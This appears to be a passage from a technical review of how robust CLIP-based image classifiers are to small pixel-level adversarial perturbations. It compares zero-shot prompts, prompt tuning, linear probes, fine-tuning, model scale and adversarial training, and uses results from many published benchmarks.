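The attack loses little strength when the attacker words the class differently from the victim. Among the four natural wordings, a mismatch leaves at most 0.92 points more accuracy, and among the three full phrases at most 0.29. Even an attacker who puts random letters in front of the class name gives up at most 3.26 points. Li and colleagues call it vital for an attacker to know the prompts, because the victim's own template gives the strongest attack in five rows out of six and comes within 0.06 points of the strongest in the other, but differences this small don't really support that claim.

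The result also contradicts Zhang and colleagues, who write that attacks optimised for "photo of a" often fail to transfer to "An image of a {label}". In the table, this substitution weakens the attack by 0.05 points.

The encoder in this experiment is almost certainly not the original CLIP, although the caption calls it "pre-trained CLIP". Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on an encoder hardened with TeCoA, which scores 10.3% at 4/255 with hand-written prompts, close to the values in the table. Its clean accuracy is about 33%, so attacks lower accuracy by about 23 points with the right template and about 22 with the wrong natural template. Transfer between templates might be different for an undefended encoder. Sheng and colleagues tested one, the ResNet-50 CLIP, on the texture dataset DTD and found it vulnerable to attacks made from all six templates they used, which included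 "a toy" and "art of the".

There is a simple reason to expect this. Write $t_k$ for the embedding of class $k$ in the attacker's wording and $t'_k$ for its embedding in the victim's, and split the difference into a part $v$ that is the same for every class and a remainder $r_k$ that is not:

$$t'_k = t_k + v + r_k$$

For an attacked image $z$ with true class $y$, the victim's margin over class $k$ is then

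$$\phi(z)\cdot(t'_y-t'_k)=\phi(z)\cdot(t_y-t_k)+\phi(z)\cdot(r_y-r_k)$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the image embedding scaled to length 1. The shared part cancels, just as it did when closing the gap between images and texts. Replacing "photo" with "image" presumably shifts all the class prompts in much the same way, so little is left over in $r_k$. Replacing "frog" with "toad" changes one class differently from the others, and a sentence about forests and antlers does so even more. On this account, an attack should survive a new template more easily than a new noun, and a new noun more easily than a long description, which is the order the evidence points to.

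### Prompts that the attacker has never seen

A victim can also use prompt tuning, which replaces the words around the class name with learned vectors. This is possible because the text encoder turns each word into vectors before processing it. An attacker who assumes the prompt is "a photo of a" then has the wrong prompt and can't guess the right one.

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adjusts the prompt separately for each image. It starts from "a photo of a", makes randomly altered copies of the image, keeps the copies on which CLIP is most certain, and changes the prompt to make the average prediction over those copies more certain. Sheng and colleagues tested it on images attacked under the original prompt. With a budget of 4.0, presumably in brightness steps, ViT-B/16 scored 0.0% on all seven usable datasets both before and after tuning. For ResNet-50 with a budget of 1.0, tuning raised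 the average from 0.5% to 1.7%.

The tuned prompts helped much more against attacks that stop early. On DTD, they raised accuracy from 7.6% to 24.4% against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and from 2.3% to 21.3% against CW, but only from 0.8% to 4.3% against PGD. DeepFool leaves an image just past the boundary between two classes, so a slight change in the prompt can shift the boundary enough to put the image back on the correct side. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which moves the image well inside the wrong class. An attacker who is unsure of the wording is therefore better off using the whole perturbation budget, even if a smaller perturbation would change the label under the guessed prompt.

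Fitting the prompt to attacked images in advance produces larger gains. In *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) attacked a set of training images, stored their embeddings, and optimised 32 prompt vectors to classify those embeddings correctly. Their attacker knew both encoders' weights but did not know that the prompt had been tuned. Under a label-free attack at 16/255, ViT-B/16 averaged 13.6% accuracy over eight datasets with hand-written prompts and 37.0% with the learned ones. Accuracy rose from 6.4% to 37.4% on flowers and from 6.6% to 19.9% on ImageNet.

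The learned prompts work because they are fitted to the embeddings of attacked images. Their unfamiliar wording can't explain these gains, because a label-free attack uses no prompts. Prompts tuned on clean images are just as unfamiliar to the attacker, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues found them much less robust. They also ran AutoAttack against the match between image and text. It reduced accuracy with hand-written prompts to 0.0% on every dataset, and with learned prompts to less than 30%.

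In their main tests of learned prompts, Li and colleagues gave the attacker the same prompt that the victim used, including the learned vectors. Tuning the prompt did not effectively improve the robustness of an ordinary CLIP model. It helped only when the image encoder had already been hardened.

### Attacks that don't depend on one wording

An attacker can also prepare for many wordings at once. The semantic-ensemble attack by Zhang and colleagues starts with a language model's answers to the question "What does a {label} look like?". It keeps the five descriptions whose embeddings are closest to that of the class name, which is meant to remove inventions such as a dog with wings. PGD then lowers the average similarity to the $M$ descriptions that remain:

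$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,t_y^{(m)}\big)$$

When all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine similarity between an image and $M$ descriptions of class $y$ equals the dot product of the image embedding and the average text embedding, $\bar t_y=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m t_y^{(m)}$. The attack is therefore equivalent to attacking a single prompt with embedding $\bar t_y$, and each step takes no more compute than a step against one prompt. Averaging partly cancels the features specific to each wording and keeps what the descriptions share about the class.

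Averaging prompt templates doesn't protect a classifier from an attacker who knows the templates. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a classifier that used averaged templates, and it lost all its ImageNet accuracy.

The semantic-ensemble attack still ignores the competing classes. An attacker could fix this by using an average description of every class in the cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues use their version to produce images for adversarial fine-tuning, so their evidence for it is indirect. Average robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 50.3% with one description per class, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. If adding descriptions steadily made the attack more general, accuracy should not rise and fall like this.

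The label-free attack avoids the wording problem completely, but it is somewhat weaker. Judging by Su and Balogh's comparison of the two attacks, keeping ordinary prompts secret would have protected at most about 10% of images.

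## Is a linear probe or a fine-tuned model safer than the zero-shot classifier?

A linear probe or fine-tuned model is probably not much safer than the zero-shot classifier if the attacker has the model's weights. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of a frozen encoder, so it keeps all of the encoder's sensitivity to small pixel changes. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, but training on clean images does not specifically target this sensitivity. There seems to be no published experiment that attacks zero-shot prompts, a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned model built on the same CLIP encoder at equal budgets, so the evidence is limited to the chain rule and several partial comparisons.

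### What the classifiers share

As before, $\phi(x)$ is the image embedding scaled to length 1, $J$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels, and $t_k$ the fixed embedding of the prompt for class $k$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the true class's lead over class $k$ in zero-shot CLIP is

$$\nabla_x\big[\phi(x)\cdot(t_y-t_k)\big]=J^{\top}(t_y-t_k)$$

A linear probe replaces each $t_k$ with a weight vector $w_k$ learned from labelled images, and adds a constant $b_k$. The constants drop out of the gradient, which becomes $J^{\top}(w_y-w_k)$, while $J$ stays the same. Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so both $J$ and the vector difference change.

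Several methods that need less compute than full fine-tuning, including prompt tuning, lie between it and a linear probe. An adapter adds a few small layers after the encoder. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ but adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, which have far fewer entries to train. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) applies LoRA to all the weight matrices in both encoders. In the table, $D$ holds the derivatives of the adapter's layers, and a prime or tilde marks a quantity that training has changed.

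| Classifier | Gradient of the lead over class $k$ | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompts | $J^{\top}(t_y-t_k)$ | original |
| Tuned prompts | $J^{\top}(\tilde t_y-\tilde t_k)$ | original |
| Linear probe | $J^{\top}(w_y-w_k)$ | original |
| Adapter after the encoder | $J^{\top}D^{\top}(t_y-t_k)$ | original |
| LoRA in both encoders | $J'^{\top}(t'_y-t'_k)$ | changed |
| Full fine-tuning with a new head | $J'^{\top}(w'_y-w'_k)$ | changed |

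The budget that closes a probe's margin is roughly

$$\varepsilon^*\approx\frac{\phi(x)\cdot(w_y-w_k)+b_y-b_k}{\|J^{\top}(w_y-w_k)\|_1}$$

A probe's large, confident scores don't show that it is robust, because the scale of the scores doesn't matter, just as it doesn't for CLIP's cosines. A probe is safer only if it finds directions along which images lie far from the class boundary relative to how far pixel changes can move them. It might do so to some extent, because labelled images show where the classes lie in the embedding space, while prompts are only a guess. Probe training also usually penalises large weights, which favours wide margins in the embedding space. But the attacker's budget is measured in pixels, and the training loss doesn't include $J$.

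In the dog photograph example, changing each pixel value by one brightness step was enough to close the margin. If a probe doubled the ratio of margin to gradient, the attacker would need two steps. The probe would have to more than quadruple the ratio to withstand an attack at 4/255.

A probe can resist adversarial images made to fool the zero-shot classifier and still be easy to attack directly. If an attack moves the image embedding by $\Delta$, the zero-shot classifier's lead for class $y$ over class $k$ changes by $\Delta\cdot(t_y-t_k)$, where $t$ denotes the text embeddings, and the probe's lead changes by $\Delta\cdot(w_y-w_k)$, where $w$ denotes its weights. Suppose the two difference vectors have equal length but are 60 degrees apart. Moving the embedding along the first then changes the probe's lead half as much as the zero-shot lead, but an attacker who knows the probe's weights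 can move the embedding along the second and get the full change in the probe's lead.

### The 2024 benchmark

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP and conventional classifiers against 11 attacks. Ten change pixels slightly. Four of these use the attacked model's gradients, four use adversarial images made on a ResNet-152, and two estimate gradients from the attacked model's output scores. The eleventh attack writes a wrong class name on the picture. The tests used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

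For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with linear probes trained on networks that had learned from ImageNet labels. The benchmark includes no linear probes on CLIP itself. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the architectures. BIM is an iterative gradient attack much like PGD, run here for 12 steps, and NES is an attack that uses only output scores.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | ViT-B/32, ImageNet backbone, probe | ViT-B/32, CLIP, zero-shot | ResNet-50, ImageNet backbone, probe | ResNet-50, CLIP, zero-shot |
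|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 37.60 | 26.79 | 34.60 | 35.30 |
| DeepFool, white-box | 9.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| BIM, white-box | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BIM, made on ResNet-152 | 94.60 | 88.30 | 42.16 | 61.80 |
| NES, output scores only | 87.30 | 61.10 | 1.10 | 17.70 |

The probe does better than zero-shot CLIP in every row with the transformer, but zero-shot CLIP does better or ties with ResNet-50. This reversal suggests that probes aren't safer than prompts in general. Differences between the backbones probably explain much of the reversal. Among the ImageNet-trained networks that Gupta and colleagues tested, the transformer was also much more robust than the ResNet-50. The transferred images may have fooled the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 more often than they fooled CLIP because they were made with a ResNet-152, a closely related network.

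Wang and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted label. With BIM, the median was 0.006 for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 with a probe and 0.002 for CLIP's, or about 1.5 and 0.5 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. The difference is threefold, but both medians are far below 8/255, where both models fail.

The figures for another transformer, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 with a probe, are unusable. The model appears to keep 91.1% accuracy under white-box BIM, but DeepFool reduces its accuracy to zero with a median perturbation of less than one brightness step. BIM must have malfunctioned on this model, because it did less damage than NES, which has no access to the gradients.

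On ImageNet, the conventional models use the classification layer they were trained with. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is less robust, but they compare accuracies under attack, which partly reflect clean accuracy. On FGSM images made on ResNet-152, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 fell from 78.7% to 76.3% and CLIP's ViT-B/32 fell from 63.4% to 61.0%, so each lost about 2.4 points. CLIP was less robust to NES, however, losing about 22 points while the conventional model lost about 7.

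The benchmark's only controlled comparison is between CLIP and CLIP-Auto, which share an image encoder but use different prompts. CLIP-Auto searches for words that lower the classification loss on ImageNet, which produces phrases such as "lovely picture show the" before the class name. Across six encoders and ten pixel attacks on ImageNet, the two never differ by more than 3.7 points, and neither is consistently better. Under the three iterative white-box attacks, both score between 0% and 0.1%. Better class vectors therefore didn't help, as Wang and colleagues also conclude. This makes a large advantage for linear probes unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because a probe can choose any class vector, including ones that no phrase produces.

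### Fine-tuning on clean images

Ghiasvand and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16 after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, as a baseline for their adversarial version of LoRA. They fine-tuned on 1, 4 or 16 labelled images per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent for 1 and 16 images.

| Dataset | Clean, 1 image | PGD, 1 image | Clean, 16 images | PGD, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.24 | 4.73 | 73.41 | 5.51 |
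| Caltech | 94.20 | 26.26 | 96.31 | 31.05 |
| DTD (textures) | 54.77 | 3.11 | 72.40 | 9.30 |
| Food | 84.99 | 2.90 | 84.32 | 2.45 |

The fine-tuned model fails on most images under attack. More training data improves robustness slightly where it also improves clean accuracy. On the textures, training on 16 images per class instead of one raised clean accuracy by about 18 points and accuracy under attack by about 6. On food, the extra data hardly changed clean accuracy and did not improve robustness. This fits the idea that labelled examples widen some margins without making the encoder less sensitive to perturbations.

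These results don't show whether the LoRA model is safer than zero-shot CLIP, because the table compares it only with adversarially trained versions. The attack may also be weaker than it should be. Five of the six adversarially trained versions with 16 images per class classified more ImageNet images correctly under PGD than under single-step FGSM. A well-tuned PGD at the same budget should be at least as strong as FGSM, so the 5.51% is best read as an upper bound on accuracy under attack.

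An experiment that keeps the prompts fixed and attacks CLIP before and after clean fine-tuning would isolate the effect of changing the encoder. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) includes both models, with fine-tuning on TinyImageNet and ten-step PGD attacks at 1/255 on 16 datasets. It has no linear probe. Fine-tuning generally lowered CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images, which complicates the comparison because it also lowers the highest robust accuracy the model could reach.

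### Does an attack on the public encoder reach the fine-tuned model?

An attacker may not have a company's fine-tuned weights but can download the encoder the company started from. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) studies such an attacker, who doesn't know the task or whether the company retrained a linear layer or the whole encoder. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) also considers models tuned with parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA.

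Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, exploit the fact that fine-tuning changes the early layers of a network least. These layers detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any task. Ban and Dong look for a single pattern $\delta$, added to every image, that makes the activations $f^1$ of the first layer as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.05}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|f^{1}(x+\delta)\big\|_F^2$$

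The expectation is over ImageNet images, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared activations. The strongest version of the attack also optimises the pattern on random noise of varying brightness and contrast, so that it depends less on ImageNet. Ban and Dong then fine-tuned each pre-trained network on ten other datasets and added the pattern to the test images.

Models fine-tuned from CLIP's ResNet-50 misclassified 93.6% of these images on average. Even the weakest of the 11 patterns compared, most of them from earlier methods, produced an error rate of 73.6%. These rates include images that the models would have got wrong anyway. As a control, Ban and Dong added 0.05 to the input images for three other pre-trained networks, and the average error was 12.5% to 13.8%. However, the perturbations were allowed to be large, up to almost 13 brightness steps, so the experiment doesn't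 show that fine-tuned models inherit CLIP's weakness to changes of one or two steps.

The averages are more reliable than the results for single datasets, because two of the tables give the same figures under different dataset names. In the column labelled CIFAR-100, eight of the 11 patterns gave the CLIP-based models an error rate of exactly 80.41%. A model that always answered "1" would have the same error rate on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. If the column is mislabelled and actually shows SVHN results, those patterns probably made the models give the same answer to every picture.

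Attacking the first layer works better after fine-tuning than before it. On a ResNet-101 trained with SimCLR, the basic first-layer pattern caused 37% error on ImageNet and 67% on the fine-tuned tasks. A pattern designed to change the network's final classification caused 88% error on ImageNet but only 44% on the fine-tuned tasks. Ban and Dong explain this by comparing the gradients that different images produce during the attack. The gradients' average cosine similarity was 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for the classification attack, so a first-layer pattern computed on some images should also work on others.

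Longer fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove the inherited weakness. In one test on STL10, a model classified 55.0% of the perturbed images correctly after five epochs (passes through the training data). By epoch 19, its accuracy on unperturbed images had risen by 1.6 points, but its accuracy on perturbed images had fallen to 29.0%.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared probes and full fine-tuning more directly in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), though none of their backbones was CLIP. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones, either adding one or three new layers to a frozen backbone or updating all the weights. They then attacked each classifier with adversarial images made using other classifiers built from the same backbone. These images worked almost as well as a white-box attack against classifiers with frozen backbones,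 but were much less effective against fully fine-tuned ones. A label-free attack on the backbone alone remained effective against both.

Arakelyan and colleagues also report that attacking the backbone beats a strong black-box attack. That claim is weaker than it sounds because they allowed the black-box attack only 10 queries per image, and they note that such methods typically need 1,000 to 100,000. The comparison with white-box attacks is more informative.

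Evidence from other tasks built on CLIP is mixed. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) attacked CLIP's ResNet-50 with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and passed the images to DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from the same network. The attack reduced the share of correct first results in CLIP's image-text retrieval from 46.24% to 0.1%, but DenseCLIP's detection score fell only from 24.0 to 20.3. Attacking DenseCLIP instead reduced its score to zero but left CLIP's retrieval at 42.08%.

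By contrast, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, fooled more than 20 models at the same budget using only CLIP's image encoder. Their attack, Patch Representation Misalignment, runs for 250 steps and turns the features of every image patch away from their original direction in many layers at once. The attacked models performed segmentation, detection, captioning and question answering, so the result doesn't give a success rate for fine-tuned classifiers.

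These two results probably differ because the attacks have different targets. Liu and colleagues disrupted CLIP's final output, which a detector doesn't use in the same way, while Hu and colleagues disrupted the features that many later systems build on. Ban and Dong's success with the first layer fits this explanation. So even if one attack on the public encoder fails against a fine-tuned model, a better-designed attack may still succeed.

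In most of this work, an attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a harder goal, which is to make the unknown model give the label the attacker intended. A private fine-tuned model offers more protection against this kind of attack, since the attacker may not know which labels it uses.

### Clean fine-tuning after adversarial training

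Adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to pixel changes. In the chain-rule formula, it reduces $J$ in the directions that matter for classification. A linear probe keeps the reduced $J$ because the encoder is frozen. Fine-tuning on clean images changes $J$ to $J'$ using a loss that no longer penalises sensitivity.

Ban and Dong tested how much robustness remains after fine-tuning, using a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR rather than CLIP. They combined ordinary or adversarial pre-training with ordinary or adversarial fine-tuning, and attacked each combination with their strongest kind of pattern, again at 0.05. The table shows the average error over ten datasets, in per cent.

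| Pre-training | Clean fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial | 68.9 | 31.6 |

With clean fine-tuning, adversarial pre-training lowered the error by only 9 points. Adversarial fine-tuning after ordinary pre-training lowered it by 48 points, and adding adversarial pre-training brought no further gain. The loss of robustness varied by attack. Against a pattern computed from the network's classification scores, adversarial pre-training followed by clean fine-tuning gave an error of 34.3%, compared with 69.3% after ordinary pre-training. Some of the robustness from adversarial pre-training evidently remained, but it didn't protect the early layers that the strongest pattern exploits.

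Each of these attacks adds the same pattern to every image. PGD tailored to each image would probably do more damage, and a hardened CLIP encoder might lose more or less of its robustness than this ResNet-50 did. There is still a good reason to freeze a hardened encoder and train a linear probe when only clean training images are available, because fine-tuning on clean images can undo the hardening, while training a probe leaves the encoder unchanged.

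## Do larger models, more data or newer training recipes help?

Larger models and more data don't protect CLIP against changes of one or two brightness steps. They may make it slightly harder to fool, but only when the changes are smaller than one step, which most studies don't test. Scale helps far more when a model trains on attacked images. One CLIP model trained this way from the start, on web-scale data, correctly classifies 60% of ImageNet images under attack with changes of up to four steps (4/255).

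### Undefended models from small to large

A vision transformer's name gives its size as a letter (base, large, huge or giant), followed by the width in pixels of the square patches it cuts the image into. Base models have just under 90 million parameters, and ViT-g/14 has about a billion.

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack on three undefended encoders: OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14. OpenCLIP, an open-source project, almost certainly trained its two encoders on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent and adds two results for ViT-B/32.

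| Encoder | Training pairs | Study | Clean | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million | Schlarmann and colleagues | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million | Cui and colleagues | 61.89 | 0.27 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | Abad Rocamora and colleagues | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION, about 2 billion | same | 77.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION, about 2 billion | same | 77.8 | 0.0 |

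The encoder grows more than tenfold from the first row to the last, and clean accuracy rises by 15.6 points, but accuracy under attack stays at zero. A larger input doesn't help either. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for 336 by 336 images at 4/255, and the model scored zero on all 15 datasets.

OpenCLIP follows OpenAI's training method closely, so these results compare sizes and datasets more than recipes. Among newer recipes, SigLIP replaces the batch-wide loss with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair, DFN and MetaCLIP select the pairs differently, and CLIPA shortens the inputs to save compute. None of these changes penalises sensitivity to small pixel changes, so there is little reason to expect them to prevent the collapse in accuracy, though they could shift the perturbation size at which it happens.

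### What a score of zero can hide

For an image $x$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it, or zero if the model already does. In these terms, robust accuracy is

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[\varepsilon^*(x)>\varepsilon\big]$$

A score of 0% at 2/255 shows only that a change of two brightness steps or less can fool the model on almost every image. Two models could both score zero even if one typically takes a twentieth of a step to fool and the other takes a full step. Testing with smaller budgets can distinguish such models, as a budget of a quarter of a step did for Gupta and colleagues' ResNet-50s.

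Encoders can also be compared by their median $\varepsilon^*$, which Wang and colleagues measured on ImageNet for six of OpenAI's encoders in their 2024 benchmark. With the iterative attack BIM, the median was 0.001 for all six, perhaps because the search over budgets used no finer steps. With DeepFool the medians differed, and the next table gives them in brightness steps, along with those for the score-based attack NES. ResNet-50x4 and ResNet-50x16 are enlarged versions of CLIP's ResNet-50 that use about 4 and 16 times the compute. ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

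| Encoder | Clean ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | DeepFool median (steps) | NES median (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.85 | 22.75 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.32 | 29.44 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 | 66.28 | 41.53 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x16 | 70.67 | 56.41 | 0.13 | 3.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.40 | 31.35 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 66.94 | 49.39 | 0.23 | 2.8 |
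| Supervised ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 6.9 |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 78.73 | 33.64 | 1.25 | 22.7 |

Among CLIP's ResNets, the median DeepFool perturbation grows with model size, from 1/20 to 1/8 of an 8-bit step. These are all too small for an 8-bit image to record, so the differences wouldn't matter to an attacker who can change each pixel value by a full step, but they suggest that scale makes the encoder slightly less fragile.

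The trend is far too weak to bring robustness by itself. Sixteen times the compute raised the median about 2.5-fold. To reach two full steps, the median would have to rise another sixteenfold, which at the same rate would take roughly 4,000 times more compute. This extrapolation is very rough because it rests on two models whose medians the benchmark gives to only one significant digit.

Some of the trend may also come from differences in clean accuracy. The medians cover all images. If misclassified images count as zero, about 40% of the values for CLIP's ResNet-50 are zero. Its overall median is then the 16th percentile of the values for images it classifies correctly, compared with the 29th percentile for ResNet-50x16. A more accurate model would therefore get a higher median even if its correctly classified images were no harder to attack.

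This bias can't explain why both transformers have higher medians than ResNet-50x16, because the transformers have lower clean accuracy. Architecture and training objective both seem to matter more than size here. The supervised ResNet-50's median is about ten times that of CLIP's ResNet-50, which is more than I would attribute to its higher clean accuracy alone.

The order is different under NES, where ResNet-50x16 ranks first. At 8/255 it kept 49.0% accuracy, compared with 30.5% for ResNet-50. Part of this advantage probably comes from its higher input resolution. ResNet-50x16 takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, which have nearly three times as many values as a 224 by 224 image, and NES has to estimate the gradient over all of them from output scores. A larger input can make this estimate worse without making the model less sensitive to perturbations.

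Patch size has no consistent effect. ViT-B/16 has slightly higher medians than ViT-B/32, but it scored lower under AutoAttack at 1/255 in *Calibrating Uncertainty*.

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness without attacks, by computing one gradient per image and scoring how well the gradient's edges line up with the image's. With ten unlabelled images per model, the scores put about 84% of model pairs in the same order as attacks did. But no two models in any group had the same accuracy under attack, so at most one of the seven vision-language models can have had zero accuracy under attack. The test therefore doesn't show whether the measure can rank several undefended CLIP models.

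### Natural shift, corruption and attack

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from its accuracy under natural distribution shift, where the test images are unaltered but come from a different source than the usual test set. CLIP's ResNet-50 is 16 points less accurate than the supervised ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, it scores 60.5% to the supervised model's 35.1%. Researchers call this advantage effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy typical of supervised models with the same ImageNet score.

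Wang and colleagues found that overlap between CLIP's training data and the test sets could explain part of the advantage. The amount of data doesn't seem to be the cause. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) reports that CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same effective-robustness trend as OpenAI's, which were trained on 400 million. More data raises accuracy on both kinds of image but doesn't move a model above the trend.

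Corruption means noise, blur and similar damage that doesn't depend on the model. CLIP did no better than supervised models on synthetic shifts of this kind in the 2024 benchmark, but scale does help. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, including SigLIP 2, DFN and EVA-CLIP, on corruptions, coloured masks, altered objects and artistic renditions. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. On average, this rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with ten times more training data and by 13.4 points with a model ten times larger. The largest SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models came close to the best model, DINOv2-G, whose rate was 10.3%. Despite the paper's title, none of these tests uses the model's gradients, so they are weak evidence of how well models resist attacks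 with a small pixel budget.

The three kinds of robustness average over different things. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the model classifies $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise, $P$ the usual source of images and $Q$ a new one. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{natural shift:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,[c(x)]\\
\text{corruption:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,[c(x+\delta)]\\
\text{attack:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}c(x+\delta)\Big]
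\end{aligned}$$

A single bad perturbation among billions barely changes an average over random $\delta$, but it reduces the minimum to zero. Web data contains plenty of sketches and odd photographs, so training on it can increase the correct prompt's lead for such images. But it contains almost no images perturbed along CLIP's gradient, and nothing in the loss reduces the encoder's sensitivity to pixels. The table of medians shows that between ResNet-50 and ResNet-50x16, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises by 34 points, while the smallest successful perturbation stays far below one brightness step.

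Training can make CLIP more robust to attacks but less accurate on natural adversarial images. Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 with TeCoA on ImageNet images attacked at a budget of 4/255 raised its ImageNet accuracy under attack from about zero to 42.5%. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet fell by less than a point, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 70.8% to 19.8%. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that a hardened CLIP was less robust than the standard one on natural adversarial images, and that SigLIP 2 was the most robust model overall.

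### Scale in adversarial training

Adversarial training computes new attacks on the training images as the model learns. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) identifies the compute this requires as an obstacle to using it on web-scale data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduced the compute with a method called AdvXL. The model first trains for a long time on small images with attacks of one or two steps, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. For ViT-B/16, shrinking the images to 112 by 112 pixels in the first stage saved about 75% of the compute and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points.

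AdvXL learns from web images, which have captions instead of labels, by training the image encoder to match the output of a frozen CLIP text encoder. All the models also train on ImageNet, so their scores aren't zero-shot. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The attack is 20-step PGD at 4/255.

| Model | Data besides ImageNet | Images seen in first stage | Relative compute | Clean | PGD |
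|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 1 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 3 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 11 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 256 million | 3 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
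| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

With ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 more than triples the compute and adds only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With ImageNet-21K and a longer schedule, the same move adds 2.2 points, so the larger model seems to need more data before its size helps. At nearly equal compute, the smaller ViT-L/16 with LAION-400M beats ViT-H/14 with ImageNet-21K by 1.7 points. These comparisons don't perfectly isolate model size. In the two larger-data runs, for example, the first-stage images were 84 by 84 pixels, or 36 patches, for ViT-H/14, but 49 patches for ViT-L/16.

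After further training on 336 by 336 images, ViT-g/14 reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model. ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% with about 60% of the compute. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% on the same benchmark after using more generated images and larger models, so the extra data doesn't have to come from the web.

Robust accuracy was still rising at the largest scale Wang, Li and colleagues tried, but it can't rise forever. Zimmerli and colleagues cite work on CIFAR-10 in which robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

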